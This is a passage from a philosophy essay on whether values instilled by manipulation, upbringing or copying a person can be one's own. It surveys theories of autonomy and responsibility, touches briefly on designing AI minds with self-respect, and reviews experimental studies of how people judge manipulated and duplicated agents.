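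Subjection also comes in degrees, increasing with the strength of the person's repudiation, with how much the influence raises the probability that she will act as intended, and with how specific the intention is. Garnett uses these degrees to separate indoctrination from education, since parents and teachers deliberately shape children's values too. Pupils at his imaginary Indoctrination High learn a fixed set of beliefs that no evidence can shake. At Enlightened College, teachers present their beliefs as provisional and train pupils to criticise them. Indoctrination High's teachers intend something quite specific and can be almost sure of achieving it, so they control their pupils much more than Enlightened College's teachers, who can't predict what theirs will end up thinking. Ordinary indoctrinators have to make beliefs rigid because they can't foresee how a flexible mind will develop.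 Diana can foresee this, so she controls Ernie as much as Indoctrination High's teachers control their graduates, even though his mind is open.

If the laboratory in case A only wants more doctors like Ines, its intention is general. The copy can reconsider her pacifism as freely as Ines can, and if Ines thought well of the project, the copy probably will too. She is hardly subject to the laboratory's will. If the laboratory made the copy to be a spokeswoman against war, and Ines's pacifism is too firm to change, the copy is more subject to its will, especially if she dislikes the idea of being used that way. The laboratory in case C wanted one particular conviction, made it far more likely, and did so by a means that a mind like Ines's would strongly reject.

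Garnett's account therefore separates the edited copy from the fresh one. It also separates the edited copy from the copy whose militarism results from a storage fault, because nobody's will lies behind the fault and her social autonomy is intact. That seems acceptable, since Garnett is describing control by other people, and a value can be foreign to a person although nobody put it there. A person can also be under somebody's control through values that fit her perfectly. The edited copy has a foreign value and is under somebody's control, while the copy produced by the fault only has a foreign value.

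### Consent, and copying oneself

De Marco imagines two offenders who change as much as they would have if the state had altered their brains without their consent. One discusses the treatment with the authorities and gives valid consent to it. The other responds to a new teaching technique that fully engages his judgement. A bypassing theorist has no reason to deny that these men act freely afterwards, even though both may have become incapable of serious crime. On this view, neither the size of the change nor the loss of old options determines whether they act freely.

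The copy could not have consented to her own creation, because she did not exist beforehand. Ines could consent to the scan, but if the copy is a new person, that consent only answers Ines's own complaint that the laboratory used her mind without permission. It gives the copy no more say in being created than parents give a child by deciding to have one.

Even so, the copy seems to remember agreeing to the scan, for reasons she still finds good, so she is unlikely to reject the laboratory's intention at once. She may change her mind when she learns that she is the copy. People who agree to a scan often expect to get up afterwards and go home, and the copy wakes with that expectation.

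Ines might also run the laboratory herself. The original would then have made the copy, and there would be no outsider whose will the copy could call foreign. *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Matheson 2023) discusses people who manipulate themselves, who on the usual view remain fully responsible. For example, suppose Jill takes a pill that she knows will soon make her flail about, and then walks into a china shop. She can't stop herself from breaking the china, but she is plainly to blame for it.

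Tracy's case is harder. At twenty-five she is a nasty person who believes that George has cheated her out of a job, and she means to kill him when he has the most to lose. In case she changes her mind, she builds a machine that will give her an irresistible desire to kill him if she hasn't done so within fifty years. Then she erases her memory of building it and accidentally erases her grudge too. Over the next ten years she spends time with nicer people and becomes nice herself. She meets George again, marries him and has children with him. By seventy-five she could not contemplate hurting him, but the machine switches on and she kills him.

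Matheson holds that the young Tracy is fully responsible for the death and that the old Tracy has at least a partial excuse. They are the same person on both the biological and the psychological theories of identity, because she changed gradually. But her younger self is "practically distinct" from her, since they share no distinctive attitudes or character traits, and it is as if a stranger had manipulated her. Her lack of control can't explain the excuse, because Jill lacked control too. Matheson also thinks that the old Tracy is more responsible than Tony, a kind man whom neuroscientists force to kill in the same way. He argues that resentment is fitting only if the person still has the attitudes that gave the wrong its meaning, but that the duties a wrong creates can outlast those attitudes. So the old Tracy still owes an apology for what she did at twenty-five, though she is no longer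 a fitting target for anger.

Matheson's argument depends on a reaction that not everyone will share. Someone might say that Tracy did exactly what she set out to do and merely took a long time over it. But if Matheson is right, a difference in character can make the will of one's earlier self as foreign, for some purposes, as anyone else's.

Tracy and her younger self are one person with two very different characters, whereas Ines and her new copy begin with the same character, whether or not they are one person. When the copy wakes, there is no practically distinct maker to blame, because Ines had the values the copy now has, and the copy would have ordered the copying too. That could change if Ines had made the copy unable to reconsider pacifism. If thirty years of experience then gave the copy every reason to abandon it, she would stand to Ines much as the old Tracy stands to the young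 one. The copy might have a stronger excuse than Tracy for acting on her inherited value, since Matheson sees no basis for holding the old Tracy even partly responsible if she were literally a different person from the young one.

Suppose that Ines orders the edit herself because she wants an opponent who knows all her arguments. The militarist copy wakes with an apparent memory of having agreed to become a militarist. But the woman who agreed was a pacifist, so the copy differs sharply from her about war from the start, whereas Tracy took decades to grow away from the person who programmed her. By Matheson's reasoning, the remembered consent should therefore do less to make the edited copy's militarism her own than the fresh copy's remembered consent does to make her pacifism her own. It may still do something, because apart from war the edited copy is very like Ines.

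### Choosing values for new minds

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that if we build an AI system that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being, we should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones we gave it. They are especially worried that people will want to build such systems with a ready-made desire to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. The demand for self-respect concerns the content of the system's values, and the demand for freedom concerns what it can do about them afterwards. Neither depends on the system's history, so one that came to want self-sacrifice through a fault would lack self-respect just as much as one whose makers had planned it.

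Adam Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) argues that if AI systems had moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Bales objects to the designing, and a fault can't violate anyone's autonomy in the way a designer can, so the maker's role matters more to him than to Schwitzgebel and Garza. The content of the value also matters, since it is a willingness to serve.

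Copying makes it easier to see which cases these objections cover. A laboratory that wanted willing servants could look for a person who, after long and honest reflection, had come to find her happiness in serving others, and make ten thousand copies of her. No one would have designed or edited the copies' values, and each copy's devotion would come from somebody's careful thought. If she had self-respect and an open mind, so would the copies, and they would meet Schwitzgebel and Garza's demands while still wanting to serve. Bales's objection may still apply, because the laboratory would have chosen whom to copy for its own convenience.

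## First values, upbringing and making inherited values one's own

Parents settle much of what a child will value before she can object, and most people don't think this stops her from growing up with values of her own. If they are right, a copy may be able to make her inherited values her own as children do, though it is hard to explain how children do this.

### The regress

Suppose a value is a person's own only if she accepted it in the light of other values that were already her own. Ines became a pacifist partly because she hated suffering and respected evidence. Her pacifism is hers only if that hatred and that respect were hers, which requires that she accepted them in the light of still earlier values of her own. But Ines was once a baby, so the series ends with values she did not accept in the light of any others. Those first values are not her own, nor are any she later accepted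 because of them, and the same is true of everyone else.

Wald, in a master's thesis on autonomy and upbringing, calls the assumption behind this argument the *ab initio* requirement, meaning that whatever makes a desire one's own must itself be one's own. Wald looks for a way to keep the requirement and finds none. A desire that nothing caused would stop the regress, but nobody would have any reason for it. A desire that caused itself would also stop it, but would have to exist before it existed. Some desires, such as those for food and sleep, may owe little to upbringing, but they are too simple to support a whole outlook, and nobody chose them.

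Christman's 1991 test, which is whether a person would have resisted the way a desire developed, has the same problem. She needs standards to resist, but a toddler has none, and an adult who judges her upbringing uses the standards it gave her.

Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, states the problem as a paradox. A person has an authentic self only to the extent that she has exercised authentic control over who she became, but she acts authentically only if she expresses an authentic self. An adult who already has both to some degree can build on them, but a newborn has neither and cannot begin to gain one without the other.

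If the argument is sound, it also applies to the fresh copy. She begins with the finished result of Ines's development, but by the same argument Ines had no values of her own to pass on. Counting Ines's history as the copy's makes the series longer, but it still ends in the same place.

Most philosophers who discuss the regress therefore reject the assumption behind it. Wald compares the emergence of autonomy with the emergence of life from lifeless matter. Anyone who rejects the assumption has to say which beginnings are good enough for autonomy to emerge.

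### Noggle's core self

Robert Noggle argues in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) that a person's first values can be her own whatever their origin. He compares addictions and implanted desires to a usurper, who takes over a state from within instead of conquering it from outside. They usurp the authority of a fairly stable core of desires, which a person uses to judge her other desires and adjust them as circumstances change. The core can also revise itself. If Ines noticed that two of her deepest commitments conflicted, she would use the rest to decide which to give up. A head injury or indoctrination can change the core without this guidance, and Noggle regards such changes as external.

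On this view, a desire is authentic or inauthentic relative to a particular self. Until a child has a core, her upbringing cannot violate it. Whatever her upbringing then puts into the core is her own, because she has no deeper self to which it could be foreign.

The fresh copy's core was complete when it came into existence, and it replaced nothing. If her pacifism is part of that core, it is her own from the moment she wakes, whether or not Ines's history is also hers.

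Wald objects that Noggle's account makes every upbringing equally good for autonomy. If a girl's parents teach her that women exist to obey, and the lesson sinks deep enough, her obedience is as much her own as another person's independence is theirs. We could still condemn her parents for oppressing her, but not for damaging her ownership of her values. The objection is more serious for manufactured minds, because parents have limited influence over what settles in a child's core, while a laboratory could write the core directly. On Noggle's account, a mind made to long for servitude would own that longing.

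The edited copy's case depends on whether her militarism is part of her core. Wald concludes that a desire is central if the person strongly identifies with it, which only she can tell, from the inside. How often she acts on a desire is a poor guide, because someone may act on a desire for coffee every morning and never have the chance to save a life, though saving a life matters more to her. Counting the other desires that support it is no better, because a gambling addict has plenty of desires that support gambling. So the militarism is the edited copy's own if she strongly identifies with it, and outside her core if it feels to her like an intrusion among Ines's old loyalties.

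Omar did have a core, and the laboratory overthrew it. In a similar case, Wald holds that the philosopher Beth's new devotion to work is foreign to the woman she was but belongs to the woman she has become. In support, Wald imagines rescuers offering to restore her old values. The new Beth would protest, just as Ann would protest at being turned into Beth, and the rescuers could not undo the dean's wrong without committing an equivalent one.

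Omar's old comrades would be in the same position if they wanted their officer back. A historical theorist can agree that they must not overwrite his values again and still deny that the pacifism is his. We shouldn't alter people's minds by force, even when their present values were forced on them.

### Widening the self

Mortimer solves the paradox differently, by denying that a self consists of one individual. He draws on the Japanese philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, who describes the self as a "we" made up of the person and the others she relies on when she acts. A child can then act authentically by relying on the people who raise her, because they are literally part of her self. Mortimer does not extend this to everyone who shapes a person. In his example, a young woman named Hana is controlled through fear by her husband and his family, and Mortimer thinks such relationships are probably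 too corrupt for the abusers to count as part of her self.

If a self can include other people, the copy's self might include Ines. The thinking behind the pacifism would then belong to the copy's wider self, even if she and Ines are two people. But Omar also relies on Ines's thinking whenever he acts on his new convictions, so reliance can't be enough to make her part of someone's self. If a relationship of trust is needed, the copy may not have one, since she and Ines may never meet.

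### Haji and Cuypers: first values and the agent to come

In a 2008 book on responsibility and education, Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers argue that a child's first values are authentic or inauthentic only relative to the agent she will become. The values are authentic if having them, and having acquired them as she did, does not prevent her from being responsible for what she later does. Mele notes that Haji divides the lives of agents who mature over time into an initial childhood stage and a later stage at which they have become free agents.

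Some early lessons easily pass Haji and Cuypers's test. A child who never learned to care whether she hurt people, or to respect evidence, could hardly become a responsible adult, so parents who instil these attitudes make her later agency possible. This helps with the difficulty Killmister raised for Mele, whose clauses seemed to count such attitudes as compelled. If parents frighten a child with pictures of hell until she can never doubt, their teaching fails the test because it leaves her unable to make judgements she could otherwise have made. Haji and Cuypers can therefore criticise some oppressive upbringings on grounds that Noggle's view rules out, but they cannot criticise an upbringing that leaves the child's later abilities intact, however unpleasant the values it teaches.

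It is unclear how the test applies to the fresh copy, who has no childhood. If we treat her starting values as we would a child's, she passes, since she already has the abilities a child must later develop to pass. The edited copy also passes, as long as she can reconsider her militarism. But the test is lenient about how a child gets her values because she cannot yet assess them, whereas the copies already can. One could reply that the copies, too, could not have assessed anything before they had values.

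### Mickey, Mike and luck

Cyr, in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck* (2020), turns the facts about childhood against historical theories. Constitutive luck, a term from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is luck in being the kind of person one is. Cyr argues as follows:

1. People can be responsible for what they do even if their characters are entirely a matter of luck. Anyone who is ever responsible for anything performed some first action for which she was responsible. She cannot already have exercised responsible control over the character it came from, or it would not have been the first.
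2. There is no relevant difference between such a person and someone like the brainwashed Beth. Both are sane, rational and aware of what their actions mean, and neither had any say in her present character.
3. So Beth can be responsible for what she does after the brainwashing, and historical theories are false.

An objector might point out that children's first responsible actions are small, such as insulting a classmate, while the victims in manipulation stories are adults who do serious things. That difference seems too slight to matter much, and the victims' actions aren't always serious. In Cyr's version of Beth's story, for example, Beth only stays late to review a manuscript.

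Mele replied in *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020) that NFMR, his condition on responsibility after manipulation, does not cover small children, so a child's first responsible action is not a counterexample to it.

This leaves open whether it matters how a small child came by her values. McKenna thinks it may not. In 2021 he proposed "Little Agent Internalism", the view that the source of a small child's first values is irrelevant and only their content matters, because some values are objectionable enough to impair moral agency. He says it is "just dumb luck" what values two such children start with.

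Mele's 2025 paper tests McKenna's proposal with Mickey, a very nice little boy who has just begun to see himself as someone people may fairly thank or resent. Mickey does something kind for a playmate, arguably the first action for which he is responsible. Mike was a young rascal until manipulators gave him Mickey's values overnight, and he now does the same kind thing. On McKenna's proposal, the two boys deserve equal credit because each acts from values he was lucky to have, but Mele is strongly inclined to give Mike none.

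He then reverses the story. Manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values, and the next morning he gleefully does something nasty. Most of us would think it unfair to blame him, although he was not responsible for being nice before. Mele's explanation is that Mickey had a small part in becoming nice. He had noticed the consequences of his behaviour and changed some of it, which gave him some control over his values, though less than responsibility requires. The manipulators replaced those values with very different ones, and without their interference he would probably not have been nasty.

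In 2020 Cyr had denied that this kind of control could matter. He argued that if someone isn't responsible for a change in her character, it makes no difference to her luck whether her own actions, someone else's or no one's caused it. Mickey's story is a reason to doubt that. A boy who stops grabbing toys because the others cry has done something towards becoming kind, even if he is too young to deserve praise. In a later paper, Cyr quotes Joel Feinberg's remark that a child's part in shaping himself grows continuously from birth. This fits better with Mele's view of Mickey than with the claim that such early efforts don't matter.

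McKenna limits his proposal to agents who develop gradually, so it does not cover copies. Cyr's argument suits a fresh copy better than it suits Beth, because Mele distinguishes Mike from Mickey by the values that Mike lost and Mickey kept, and the copy has lost none. If the copy is a new agent, she did nothing to form her character, like a child about to perform her first responsible action. A historical theorist who holds the child responsible needs some other reason to treat the copy differently.

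### Whether a copy is like a child

The most promising reason to treat a child's first values differently from a copy's is that children develop gradually. A three-year-old who cannot yet ask why she should be kind has only a rough liking for being kind. By the time that liking has become a conviction, she can question it. The copy receives a fully formed conviction and a fully developed ability to question it at the same moment.

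Having no childhood is in one way an advantage for the copy. Every child spends years absorbing habits and opinions she can't examine, and indoctrinators use those years. Nobody could indoctrinate the copy this way, because in her first minute she can ask whether killing in war is always wrong and look for weak steps in the arguments.

The copy reviews her pacifism by Ines's standards and with Ines's evidence, so she will almost certainly reach Ines's answer. Over twenty years, Ines adjusted her pacifism and her sense of what counts as a good argument about war to fit each other, and the copy inherited both. Her first review is therefore little independent check on either. A child also judges by standards that other people gave her, but they usually come from several people who disagree, and she tries them out before they are settled. She might repeat her father's opinion at school, find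 that others reject it, and reconsider.

A defender of the copy can reply that Ines's own review would have been just as predictable on the day of the recording, and nobody would conclude that her pacifism wasn't hers. But Ines's own choices made her predictable, whereas the copy was predictable from the moment she woke. This difference disappears if Ines's history counts as the copy's. Otherwise it shrinks with time, because the copy has experiences that Ines never had, perhaps starting with learning that she is a copy.

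In *On Becoming an Adult*, Franklin-Hall (2013) argues that two people with the same psychology may deserve different treatment because they are at different stages of life. On his account, parents may restrict a capable sixteen-year-old in ways that would insult an equally capable adult because the restrictions postpone the young person's control of a life she has not yet built, but would interrupt the adult's control of her life.

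Franklin-Hall's argument does not easily justify letting the laboratory make the copy wait a few months before she commits herself to anything important. The delay might seem reasonable because she is minutes old, has no job or household of her own, and could use the time to find out which of Ines's commitments she wants to keep. But the argument relies on young people in general going through such a period and then taking full control of their lives as a matter of course. A rule that applied only to copies would be harder to reconcile with treating them as equals. The copy could still choose to wait.

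Developers of AI systems also have to consider whether values can be a mind's own if someone else instilled them. In its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character it wants its AI models to have, Anthropic says it hopes training will be compatible with Claude's choices being its own. "Everyone's character comes from somewhere," the company writes, and it hopes Claude's actions and attitudes will at least be a coherent, rational and endorsed expression of who Claude is.

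This is closest to a structural theory. Matheson's account of ownership centers on coherence and Frankfurt's on endorsement, and the hope does not depend on how Claude acquired its values. The remark about everyone's character is the comparison with upbringing. Anthropic also accepts that training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Christman would have a further worry, since his test excludes reflection when distorting influences have guaranteed its outcome.

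### Alice and the upkeep of a value

A person who has made a value her own can lose control of it later. Mele drew this lesson from the case of Alice, an addiction specialist who made herself a heroin addict for research and then could not stop. In 1993 he proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that she should. A devoted father who could never stop loving his children meets this condition because he has no wish to stop, but Alice does not.

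Weimer thinks this condition is too easy to meet. He imagines another addict, also called Beth, who has exceptional willpower and access to good clinics, so she would succeed in giving up heroin if she ever judged it best. But she never considers quitting, because she is always enjoying one dose or looking for the next, and if she did consider it, she would tell herself that everything was under control. She satisfies Mele's condition, yet she is as stuck as Alice.

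Weimer therefore adds a requirement about noticing, which he adapts from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson held that an autonomous person stays ready to review her plans when there is enough evidence against them, and that she decides how much is enough. Weimer denies that this is up to her. Suppose Alice resolves to reconsider her experiment only if her husband asks her to, and then learns that heroin is more dangerous than she thought. This is not evidence about whether her husband is reliable, so under Arneson's rule she has no reason to revisit her resolution, although she plainly ought to reconsider the experiment. Weimer concludes that whether evidence calls for a review is a matter of fact that she can get wrong. His condition therefore requires her to be ready and able to review her plans when a review is due, and able to act on the result.

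A person can go for years without thinking about a value, but she must be disposed to reconsider it if evidence calls for that, even if such evidence never comes. It doesn't matter why someone lacks the ability to reconsider. A woman who lost it in a car accident fails this requirement just as much as one who destroyed it on purpose. Likewise, a copy fails it whether her makers prevented her from doubting her values or a storage fault did.

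If the laboratory recorded Alice after she had changed her mind, the copy would wake with a craving she already wanted to be rid of. If the craving survived the move to a new body, she would be unable to end it. The copy would be worse off than Alice, who at least chose the experiment.

### New evidence against pacifism

Suppose that Ines's pacifism rests partly on her belief that negotiators ended a massacre in a neighbouring country while foreign generals were demanding an invasion. She has cited the episode in arguments for years. Three years after the copying, historians gain access to the state archives and discover that the killers stopped because foreign troops had secretly crossed the border. The copy, who now works at another hospital, reads about the discovery.

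The copy must first see that the discovery matters. She seems to remember answering arguments for humanitarian war many times, and could easily mistake the discovery for another of those arguments. Weimer lets people dismiss arguments they have already weighed, and perhaps the copy can rely on Ines's weighing of the old ones. But this evidence is new to both of them, and it undermines one of their main examples. If the copy can't tell it apart from the arguments she remembers, she fails Weimer's condition, and Ines would fail it for the same reason.

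The case is harder if the archives were always open and Ines never looked. Weimer considers evidence that a person ought to have taken into account when she formed a value. He leaves open whether to say that this evidence doesn't call for a later review or that neglecting it made her less autonomous in developing the value. The first option gives an odd result for the copy, since it would excuse her from looking now because Ines should have looked then. On the second, Ines's neglect makes the copy less autonomous only if Ines's history is also the copy's. If it isn't, the evidence is new to the copy and she ought to consider it.

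When the copy reviews her pacifism, she has to work out how much of it depended on the massacre. If Ines opposed war mainly because she thought it never achieved anything, the discovery seriously weakens the copy's reason for being a pacifist, and she may have to conclude that some wars are justified. If Ines thought killing was wrong even when it would save more lives, the copy can rationally remain a pacifist, though she should stop praising the negotiators.

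If she concludes that some wars are justified, Weimer doesn't require her feelings to change immediately. But if a year later she still can't rid herself of her pacifism, and finds herself condemning colleagues who enlist even though she believes they are right, then she is stuck with it as Alice is with heroin.

If she keeps her pacifism instead, that doesn't prove the value is hers, because Weimer's condition is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. But she now has things that other theorists found missing on her first day. McKenna wanted an agent to have had an opportunity to shape her values, and the copy has now had one if she could have given up her pacifism. On Cyr's account, a person's character becomes less a matter of luck as she reflects on it, refines it and endorses it, so the copy would be more responsible for refusing to work for the arms manufacturer now than on the morning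 she woke. Omar could gain in the same way if he had gone through the same review.

A sceptic may say that the copy is still only carrying out Ines's programme. If she gives up pacifism because of her concern for the victims of massacres, she is acting on a concern she inherited. If she gives it up for reasons unconnected with anything she valued before, the change merely happened to her. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts this dilemma from Galen Strawson and presents it as a problem for anyone who tries to become a different sort of person. She answers that a person's present values can depend on the ones she is trying to acquire, as well as the other way round. A copy who wanted her convictions to come from her own thinking could be guided by that aim before she had achieved it.

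The copy might also make Ines's outlook her own without changing her mind about war. Mortimer recalls an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a woman thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar and childish. She suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, looks again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple and youthful. She was polite throughout, so only her view of her daughter-in-law changes. Similarly, the copy may remember one of Ines's colleagues, who enlisted, as weak. If she thinks about him patiently and comes to see that he was brave, she is still a pacifist, but her understanding of the people she disagrees with now differs from the one in the recording.

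Sudden changes may do less to make the copy's values her own. Cyr discusses Marcela Herdova's argument that major changes of character resemble manipulation because they are transformative experiences, which a person cannot rationally choose for the reasons that would justify them. Cyr accepts the resemblance. A wicked man who becomes good through a religious conversion may deserve some credit for his first good deed, but much less than someone who had worked at becoming good. By that reasoning, if the copy lost her pacifism in a single night after witnessing an atrocity, she might at first have a weaker claim to her new view than she would have had to Ines's pacifism if she had spent years reconsidering it.

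## What experiments show about judgements of manipulated and duplicated people

The case for historical theories rests largely on how readers react to stories such as Mele's about Ann and Beth. The two philosophers are equally devoted to their work, but Beth is devoted only because brainwashers made her so. Most readers feel that Beth's devotion isn't really hers. This supports a historical theory only if they are reacting to her past, and not to something they imagine about her present mind or to their anger at the dean who ordered the brainwashing. People are often wrong about why they react as they do, so introspection can't reliably settle this. Experimenters can change one feature of a story at a time and see whether the reaction changes.

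### Lost control or a damaged mind

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gave 240 people a story about Bill, who hates Mrs White. He thinks clearly, decides to kill her, does it, and endorses what he has done. Half read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, took Bill from an orphanage as a baby and arranged his upbringing so that he would want Mrs White dead. The others read that a family adopted Bill before Dr Z could start, and that he came to hate her by chance. In the first group, 36 per cent agreed that Bill killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent in the second.

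Incompatibilists, who think that nobody is free if earlier causes determine everything, attribute such reactions to Bill's lack of ultimate control over what he values. Many compatibilists attribute them to a belief that manipulation has damaged his mind. Sripada therefore asked people how far they agreed with statements about two kinds of damage. Some statements concerned corrupted information, for instance that Bill acted on falsehoods about Mrs White. Others concerned his "deep self", for instance that the killing did not reflect who he truly was. The more people agreed with these statements, the less free they thought he was. In a statistical model of the answers, the two kinds of perceived damage accounted for 82 per cent of the difference between the groups, and whether Dr Z had raised him made no significant further difference.

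In a second study, 120 new participants read the Dr Z version with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66 per cent said that he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people judge free will by the abilities compatibilists have always emphasised, and that the historical conditions some compatibilists have added are unnecessary.

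If that is right, the reaction to Beth may have a similar source. Whatever Mele stipulates, a reader may still imagine that the old Beth survives and wants to go home. A structural theorist can explain that reaction, since a surviving self that conflicts with her conduct would be part of her present psychology.

The study is weaker support for this than the figures suggest. Two of the three statements about Bill's deep self mention Dr Z, and one is that Bill killed only because Dr Z wanted him to. Anyone who had read that Dr Z never carried out his plan had an obvious reason to reject that statement, whatever they thought of Bill's mind, so the answers partly measure the manipulation whose effect they are supposed to explain. The third statement doesn't mention Dr Z and also predicted judgements of freedom, but people may have felt first that Bill was unfree and then looked for something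 wrong with him. Bill also had no settled values to lose, so a historical theorist who objects to Beth's loss of hers could accept everything Sripada found about him.

The answers bear on authenticity as well as freedom. Among participants who read that Dr Z raised Bill, an average of 38 per cent agreed with statements that the killing conflicted with his deep self, while 63 per cent agreed with statements about corrupted information. Many of them seem to have thought that the hatred was Bill's own and that Dr Z had misled him. This is mildly encouraging for the fresh copy, who knows as much about war as Ines does, though the copy may be badly wrong about herself. Sripada also suspects that people do not judge an agent unfree when a designer creates all of her mental states without overwriting any, as Mele's goddess Diana does. Neither study tested this prediction.

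### What the manipulator intended

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw varied the manipulator's intention rather than the manipulated person's state of mind. They told 78 people about industrial workers who raid a village during a food shortage, stealing food and killing innocent people. In one version the government caused the shortage to bring about the attack, and in the other it caused the shortage by accident. The workers never learn what the government intended. People agreed less strongly that the workers were to blame when the government had planned the attack (an average of 4.35, against 5.32 when the shortage was an accident).

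In a second study, with 334 people, the government always had the same plan, but the workers raided either the village it had in mind or a different one. People blamed the workers slightly more when they raided the other village (4.27 against 3.89), but blamed the government equally in both versions. In later studies, people were more inclined to say that the government *made* the workers do it when the action matched the plan, and this judgement seemed to explain much of the reduction in blame.

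The workers keep their own values throughout, and their minds are the same in every version, so neither a structural theory nor a theory about how people acquire their values predicts any difference. The result fits better with the view of philosophers, including some De Marco and Cyr discuss, who think that the manipulator's part matters in itself. But it concerns blame, and it doesn't apply well to the question of whether a person's values are her own. Suppose the laboratory in case C edited the copy so that she would work for one arms manufacturer, and she joins its rival instead. People might blame her a little more for that, but it would be odd to conclude that her militarism had become more her own.

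Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated intention from bypassing in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of their stories a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man called Cedric falls and dies. Participants rated causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame, which the experimenters averaged into a single score from 1 to 7. The businessman's score did not depend significantly on whether the first cause was a human being or an animal, whether the tourist dropped the object on purpose, or whether he foresaw the businessman's jump. Other changes did lower it. These are the averages for stories in which the second person also meant to kill:

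| What the first person adds | Second person's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to make the second person act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| An intention that the action should kill | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypassing, for example with a mind-controlling drug | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only bypassing took the score below 4, the point at which people neither agree nor disagree. The two smaller drops may have little to do with being manipulated, because the same drops occurred where manipulation was impossible. People held the tourist less responsible when the businessman also meant to kill Cedric, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done.

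This is good evidence that bypassing matters to people, as Mele's theory predicts, but it doesn't favour his theory over a structural one. The drug gives the businessman a desperate desire to kill somebody, unconnected to the rest of his mind. He is more like Larry, the hypnotised bank robber, than like Beth, so Matheson can say that the businessman doesn't own his desire either. To tell the theories apart, an experiment would need a case in which someone is given a whole, coherent outlook.

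The bypassing in these experiments was also always deliberate. Murray and Lombrozo mention a 2013 study by Feltz that comes closer to an accident. It found that people excused an agent significantly less when a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than when another person had. If people judge copies the same way, they will hold the edited copy less responsible for her militarism than a copy who got hers from a storage fault. That counts against the idea that the maker's intention makes no difference, at least for responsibility. A defender of the idea could reply that people are responding to the control Garnett describes, which is a different problem from having a foreign value.

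### A dictator's son

Somebody plotted Bill's upbringing, but a child can also acquire terrible values from a parent who is fond of him. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up watching his father at work, adopts his values, and as ruler sends people to torture chambers on a whim. On reflection, he wholeheartedly wants to be this sort of person. Wolf doubted that JoJo was responsible, since hardly anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

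Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, asked three groups of 30 students to rate how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7. The first group read about his cruelty but not his childhood, and rated him 5.8 on average. The second also read that he was raised in a country cut off from the world, and rated him 4.77, though nobody in the group thought him blameless. The third read that he had also spent a year abroad, where he saw rulers treat their subjects with respect. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected this to increase the blame, but the third group's average was 4.93, not significantly different from the second's.

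The upbringing therefore reduced blame without removing it, which fits Cyr's view that history affects how responsible someone is, not whether he is responsible at all. The groups were small, and Faraci and Shoemaker think the survey is worth repeating. They also suspect that people blame JoJo less because he doesn't know that ill will is wrong, although people may think he should have worked it out. If they are right, the result may have no bearing on autonomy, which McKenna thinks requires less knowledge than responsibility does. JoJo could be less to blame because of his ignorance and still govern himself by values that are entirely his own.

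We can't infer from the JoJo case how people would judge Omar, whose new value many of them admire. *Huck vs. Jojo* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2015) tested the assumption that whatever excuses a person from blame also disqualifies him from praise, and found it too simple. Moral approval may also affect judgements of ownership. *Good Selves, True Selves*, also by Faraci and Shoemaker, describes research by George Newman, Joshua Knobe and others which suggests that people usually attribute good actions to a person's true self and bad ones to something external.

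This could distort reactions to the copies. Someone who admires pacifism may accept it as the fresh copy's own and find the edited copy's militarism foreign before thinking about where either came from. Reversing the values would help show whether this happens. Suppose the laboratory recorded a thoughtful militarist and edited his copy into a pacifist. A historical theory gives no reason to treat that copy more favourably than Ines's edited copy merely because his new value is better. If people favoured him for that reason, their reaction to case C would be weaker evidence for such a theory than it seems.

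### One person in two places

Unlike the cases of Bill and JoJo, those of the militarist's copy and Ines's copy raise the question of whether people credit a copy with the original's past. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether ordinary judgements follow the rule, which many philosophers take for granted, that nobody can be in two places at once. In the first of six experiments, 100 adults read about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter at home on Earth. In one version, a man steps out on Venus, where Derek's wife hugs him. In the other, a man also steps out on Mars at the same moment, and Derek's mother hugs him there. Of those who read the second version, 70 per cent thought the best description was that Derek hugged both women.

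Results were similar in scenarios where surgeons put the two halves of Derek's brain into new bodies, where the men on Venus and Mars stayed there for a week, and where one of the men gained weight while the other lost it. If people think about Ines in this way, they will say that the copy treated the wounded, and a historical theorist who trusts their judgement can count the twenty years as the copy's own.

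But Derek's house on Earth is empty after he uses the machine, so neither man has a rival with a better claim to be him. In case A, Ines gets up from the scanner and goes home. Derek's story is closer to one in which the scan kills her and the laboratory makes two copies. The wording of the questions matters too. *One but not the same* reports two pre-registered studies that support the criticism that experiments on personal identity may fail to engage the ordinary concept of it. It recommends paying attention to how people use names, descriptions and pronouns. Weaver and Turri partly meet this concern, because several of their questions simply ask where Derek is or what he did.

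Children may doubt that a duplicate gets the original's mind. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster that a machine appeared to duplicate. The children thought the duplicate had more of the original's physical properties than its memories. According to Scientific American, about half doubted that the two hamsters shared memories, and about 70 per cent doubted it when the experimenters had introduced the first hamster by name.

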